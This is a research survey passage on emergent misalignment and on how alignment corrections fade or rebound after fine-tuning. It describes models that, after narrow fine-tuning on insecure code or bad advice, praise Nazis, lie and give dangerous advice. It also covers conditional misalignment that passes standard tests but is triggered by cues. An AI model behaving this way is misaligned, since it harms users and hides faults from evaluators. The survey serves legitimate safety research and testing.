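Huang and colleagues repeated the rebound experiment on newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. When the models were trained on safe examples and then on unsafe ones, their safety quickly fell back to its starting level. Models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on flawed answers also returned to their earlier behaviour after a few steps on benign data. But the return was rapid regardless of how long the first training stage lasted, which gives little support to Ji and colleagues' claim that deeper alignment reverts faster.

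They also propose a different account of the rebound. Fine-tuning lowers the probability of what a model currently predicts and raises the probability of what the data contain. Let $a$ be the share of aligned answers. In the simplest version, with answers of one token, the change in $a$ is proportional to

$$a(1-a)\,\big[-aA + (1-a)B + F\big].$$

$A$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the aligned answers, given that the answer is aligned, and it measures how concentrated those answers are. $B$ is the same measure for the other answers, and $F$ is the contribution of the new data. The first two terms make up the rebound.

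If a model is 90% aligned and has ten equally likely misaligned answers, $B$ is 0.1. If it always refuses in the same words, $A$ is 1 and the rebound is −0.89. If it has ten equally likely refusals, $A$ is 0.1 and the rebound is −0.08. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safety data, ranging from a single fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets reached lower safety scores, and their scores fell faster from the same score than other models' did.

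This formula has no term for the amount of pretraining. When $A$ and $B$ are equal, the rebound pushes the model towards 50% aligned answers, whatever the pretrained model did. The formula describes a push away from the model's current predictions rather than towards its pretrained behaviour, although the two can look alike in an experiment.

A test for a real pull towards pretraining needs later training data that is unrelated to safety, and Huang and colleagues did try such data. Safety also fell in this test, and it fell faster after narrow training. But the data was a cleaned version of Alpaca, which they had already used to teach the pretrained models to follow instructions before the experiment began. The models may have been returning to what Alpaca had taught them rather than to their pretraining.

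The models also did not return completely to their original state. Huang and colleagues took Gemma checkpoints whose safety scores had returned to the starting level and measured the probability they gave to the original safety data. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 for a model that had never been trained on those data and −1.041 for one that had been trained on them for 1,024 steps and then reverted. The reverted model therefore gave the tokens about 40% higher probability, on a geometric average. The more first-stage training a model had received, the faster it became safe again when retrained on the same data. This resembles the leftover from the initial weights in the one-equation model, which had no effect on the training example but changed the answer to a new example.

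Changing the pretraining data tests more directly how much pretraining matters. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the data contained about AI systems. In one version, they added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the pretraining data. On questions with one aligned and one misaligned option, this reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After identical further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained without the documents chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model pretrained with them did so 9% of the time.

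Two other results don't fit the spring analogy. A model pretrained on extra documents about misbehaving AI systems ended up less misaligned after further training than the model pretrained without them. Adding the good documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so the order of the data matters as well as the amount.

The evidence therefore suggests that later fine-tuning often weakens a correction, and that pretraining has effects that fine-tuning doesn't remove. It doesn't establish that the size of the pretraining data causes the model to revert, or that rebound grows in proportion to that size.

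### Checking a correction after further training

An operator who corrects a deployed model can expect the correction to fade, whichever explanation is right. The operator should test it again after every later round of fine-tuning, including rounds on harmless data. The tests need to be large enough to detect a rare failure. If the fault occurs in 1% of answers, 100 independent test prompts will miss it about 37% of the time, and 300 prompts about 5% of the time.

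Testing answers alone is not enough, because Huang and colleagues' models behaved alike but differed in how quickly they would change. An operator with access to the weights can also measure the probabilities of the corrected and uncorrected answers, which may shift well before the model's usual answer does. Scoring complete answers, including ones with unusual openings, helps show whether the correction goes beyond the first few tokens.

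A more direct check is to copy the corrected model, fine-tune the copy on the kind of data it will be trained on later, and record how quickly the fault returns. The data should be ordinary examples from the operator's work, because data that contain the old fault would bring it back whether or not the model tends to revert. If the correction fades, the operator can vary the wording of the correction data, leave examples with very large gradients out of the later fine-tuning, or stop that fine-tuning earlier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping early often avoided misalignment from narrow fine-tuning while keeping 75% to 87% of the progress on the task.

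Operators can also benefit from keeping the original correction data and the last set of weights that passed the tests. The traces that let an old fault return quickly may also help a model relearn a lost correction from the same data in fewer steps than it first needed.

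## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

A correction can also change more than intended, because a few thousand fine-tuning examples are consistent with many lessons. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Emergent misalignment is now the general name for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples.

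A prior can decide which rule a model learns from its training data. Compare a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", with a broad one, "harm the user whatever the request". If both make the training answers equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even 6,000 examples don't change the odds between them. If those odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the broad rule, adding ten ordinary helpful conversations, each twice as likely under the narrow rule, changes them to about 51 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule. But such conversations don't count against a conditional rule, "harm the user when the request resembles the coding examples", however many we add, because it predicts both the insecure code and the helpful conversations.

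### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for help with Python, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. The fine-tuned models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

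Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Neither control produced the effect in their tests. The educational control is more informative because those models also learned to write insecure code, so the effect seems to depend on whether the request gives an innocent reason for the flaws.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data did give misaligned answers when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational.

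The rate of harmful answers varies widely with the model, the data and the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on data that was 90% insecure code. When the prompt asked for answers in a code template, the rate was 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1. Without the template, the rates were below 0.4% and 2.1%.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every incorrect dataset caused broad misalignment, and the matching correct ones did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

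### The search for a narrower solution

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for causes in the training process, the model's earlier state and the data. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, and Phi-4 for some tests, on insecure code and several kinds of bad advice. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

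Lower training loss usually went with more misalignment. Zhang and colleagues then tried to find a solution that fitted the data without the broad harm. They trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, which vary the step size during training, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better score. The largest such advantage was about 17 points on 24 test questions but only about 2 on 320 questions about harmful topics, so the larger figure was probably noise. On the 320 questions, runs with higher training loss tended to be more harmless, with a correlation of 0.75.

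The search was limited, because these schedules changed the route that training took but not the model, the data or the objective. A narrow solution does exist. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes how Soligo and colleagues reached one, but only by adding a penalty for moving the model's predictions away from the original model's. They found the broad solution more stable and efficient. Ordinary fine-tuning thus seems to have an implicit bias towards the broad solution, which an explicit penalty can overcome.

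Early stopping, the remedy reported in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, often works because models learn the task before they become misaligned. One model trained on insecure code could do the task at step 8 while still aligned, and was misaligned by step 40.

### What earlier activations predict

If a prior affects which lesson a model learns, the model's state before fine-tuning should help predict its later behaviour. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations for each test question before the narrow fine-tuning and measured their squared size along 150 random directions. They fitted a weighted sum of these measurements to the harmlessness scores after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variance in those scores. For a model trained on financial advice and tested on 1,414 everyday questions, the typical error fell from 26.5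 points to about 20.

They also compared the fine-tuned models with the pretrained model, which had never learned to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The correlation between their average scores on each question was only about 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the variance. For how much the scores varied between answers to the same question, it was about 0.2. These are some of the average scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and insecure code:

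| Subject of the question | Pretrained model | Instruction-following model | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling bored | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Making money quickly | 86.6 | 97.1 | 79.8 |
| Gender roles | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Having had enough of one's husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |

Activations recorded before the model had seen any harmful examples helped predict its scores after fine-tuning, which supports a role for the prior. But they left about half or more of the variance in those scores unexplained. The prior alone did not determine the outcome, because fine-tuning the same model on different datasets produced noticeably different scores on the same questions.

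The result also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Activations from the instruction-following model predicted the scores about as well as those from the pretrained one. Both sets encode what a question is about, and some questions are more likely than others to get harmful answers. An operator also couldn't use the method to predict the scores before fine-tuning, because fitting it requires scores from the fine-tuned model.

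### Personas learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues propose that the prior consists of characters. A model that predicts web text has to continue the words of villains, cynics and satirists as well as those of helpful experts. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the characters who would give it more active, because this raises the probability of bad advice and so lowers the loss. Those characters' other behaviour also becomes more likely, so the model becomes harmful in general.

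To test this, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for part of its pretraining data. Using 44 test prompts, they compared the activity of the autoencoder's 2.1 million latents before and after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad advice. From the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most, they selected the ten whose directions caused the most misalignment when added to the original model's activations.

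The strongest latent was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unrestricted persona. Wang and colleagues call it "toxic persona". Several others concerned sarcasm or satire, including sarcastic bad advice.

The latents were chosen for their effect on the original model, so that effect alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that subtracting the same directions reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on several different datasets. The change in the toxic persona latent also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report similar results for four open-weight models. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned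 ones almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewarded the model's own answers when they were incorrect. This reward carries much less information than thousands of written examples, so they suggest that what the model had already learned made the broad behaviour easy to reach.

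### Forgetting and overlap

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the effect to models forgetting their earlier safety training. One of Zhang and colleagues' results fits this account. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers people posted on a question-and-answer website, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

But forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and training it on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Qwen also didn't simply return to its pretrained behaviour in the table above. After training on insecure code, it was more harmful than the pretrained model on the questions about boredom and money, but less harmful on those about gender roles and husbands. This comparison is rough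 because pretrained models don't follow instructions well.

Another account explains the broad change by the overlap between training and test prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model before fine-tuning to measure the distance between each test prompt's activations and the average for the training prompts. They did this for 12 combinations of model and dataset, with 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

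The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because Li and colleagues first averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. For the advice datasets, but not for insecure code, the nearer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which could account for part of the pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning moved their models' activations for training and test prompts in similar directions. The movements were more alike for test prompts that had overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning. This relationship was strong in a middle layer but much weaker in the last layer.

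Li and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of the persona account. When they rewrote training data from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing its content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also tested a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own "misalignment direction" lowered that rate to 1.3%, but removing a direction derived from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. This is strong evidence against a single universal misalignment direction. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's account, because that account involves several personas and OpenAI found that different datasets activated different mixtures of them.

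They also argue that a model instructed to be evil doesn't show the same link between distance and harm. The correlation for instructed models averaged −0.08, but individual models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. For Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the correlation was almost the same whether the model was instructed or fine-tuned.

Personas and overlap can both be part of the explanation, because personas concern what kind of behaviour the model learns and overlap concerns which prompts bring it out. For example, a model could learn to act like a malicious character but do so mainly on prompts that resemble its training data.

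### Text about AI in pretraining

If characters in pretraining text shape later behaviour, developers might prevent some misalignment by changing that text. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining, misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. They also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions from a textbook for which the researchers had written no documents. Documents about misbehaving AI systems had no effect on those questions.

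Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices more by adding documents with good examples of how an AI system should act than by removing text about AI. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rate only to 31%. Adding the documents in a final stage, covering the last 1% of pretraining, also worked. After instruction and safety training, models that received them in that final stage made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that received them throughout pretraining.

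The resulting prior largely persisted when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The models' rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same, which counts against a general tendency for models to revert to pretraining, at least with harmless data of this kind.

In Tice and colleagues' experiments, models from every pretraining condition became broadly misaligned (emergent misalignment) after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, and no condition consistently protected models better than the others. So a prior can set a model's default behaviour and still be overridden by a narrow set of harmful examples. They trained only one model per condition, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance.

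### Repair with a few good examples

Correcting a misaligned model takes much less training than pretraining a new one. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on insecure code had misaligned it. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps, but the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Retraining on good data from another field may therefore suppress the broad misalignment without removing the tendency to write insecure code.

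The speed of the repair may be partly an artefact of answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between risky and safe financial advice when training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, which then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that attempts at repair occasionally made models less safe, depending on the training method that had misaligned them.

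Further training can leave the conditional rule in place even when the model passes the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard test questions but still give misaligned answers when prompts contained cues from the code data.

Mixing good examples into the harmful data had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes were evidence against being harmful everywhere, but not against being harmful whenever fish or the sea came up.

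A different remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so the data no longer suggest a malicious assistant. It also prevented misalignment on standard questions, but prompts similar in form to the instruction could then trigger misalignment, even when they had the opposite meaning.

### What an operator can predict

An operator planning a narrow correction can make rough predictions. Correct answers written by a language model are unlikely to cause broad misalignment, judging by the controls for code and advice. Answers collected from people are less predictable, as the chemistry data showed. If the training data contain errors, harmful behaviour is most likely on prompts that resemble the training prompts in topic or format. Measuring that resemblance before fine-tuning can help the operator decide which prompts to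 test most heavily.

Nobody can yet predict how often a given model will misbehave after a given correction. The share of bad data is only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice in the training mixture was wrong, but for code the figure was 75%. Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment with only 5% insecure code. The toxic persona latent also became more active at 5% bad data, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment test, so monitoring a model's internals may detect a problem earlier than checking its answers.

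Measured rates are also hard to compare between studies, because they depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. In Li and colleagues' check, scores from a language model had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human scores. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes comparing each fine-tuned model with the model it started from, and pairing every harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. An operator who corrects a model by fine-tuning can make a similar comparison by training a second copy on harmless data of the same length and format. If both copies change in the same way, the content of the correction is probably not the cause.
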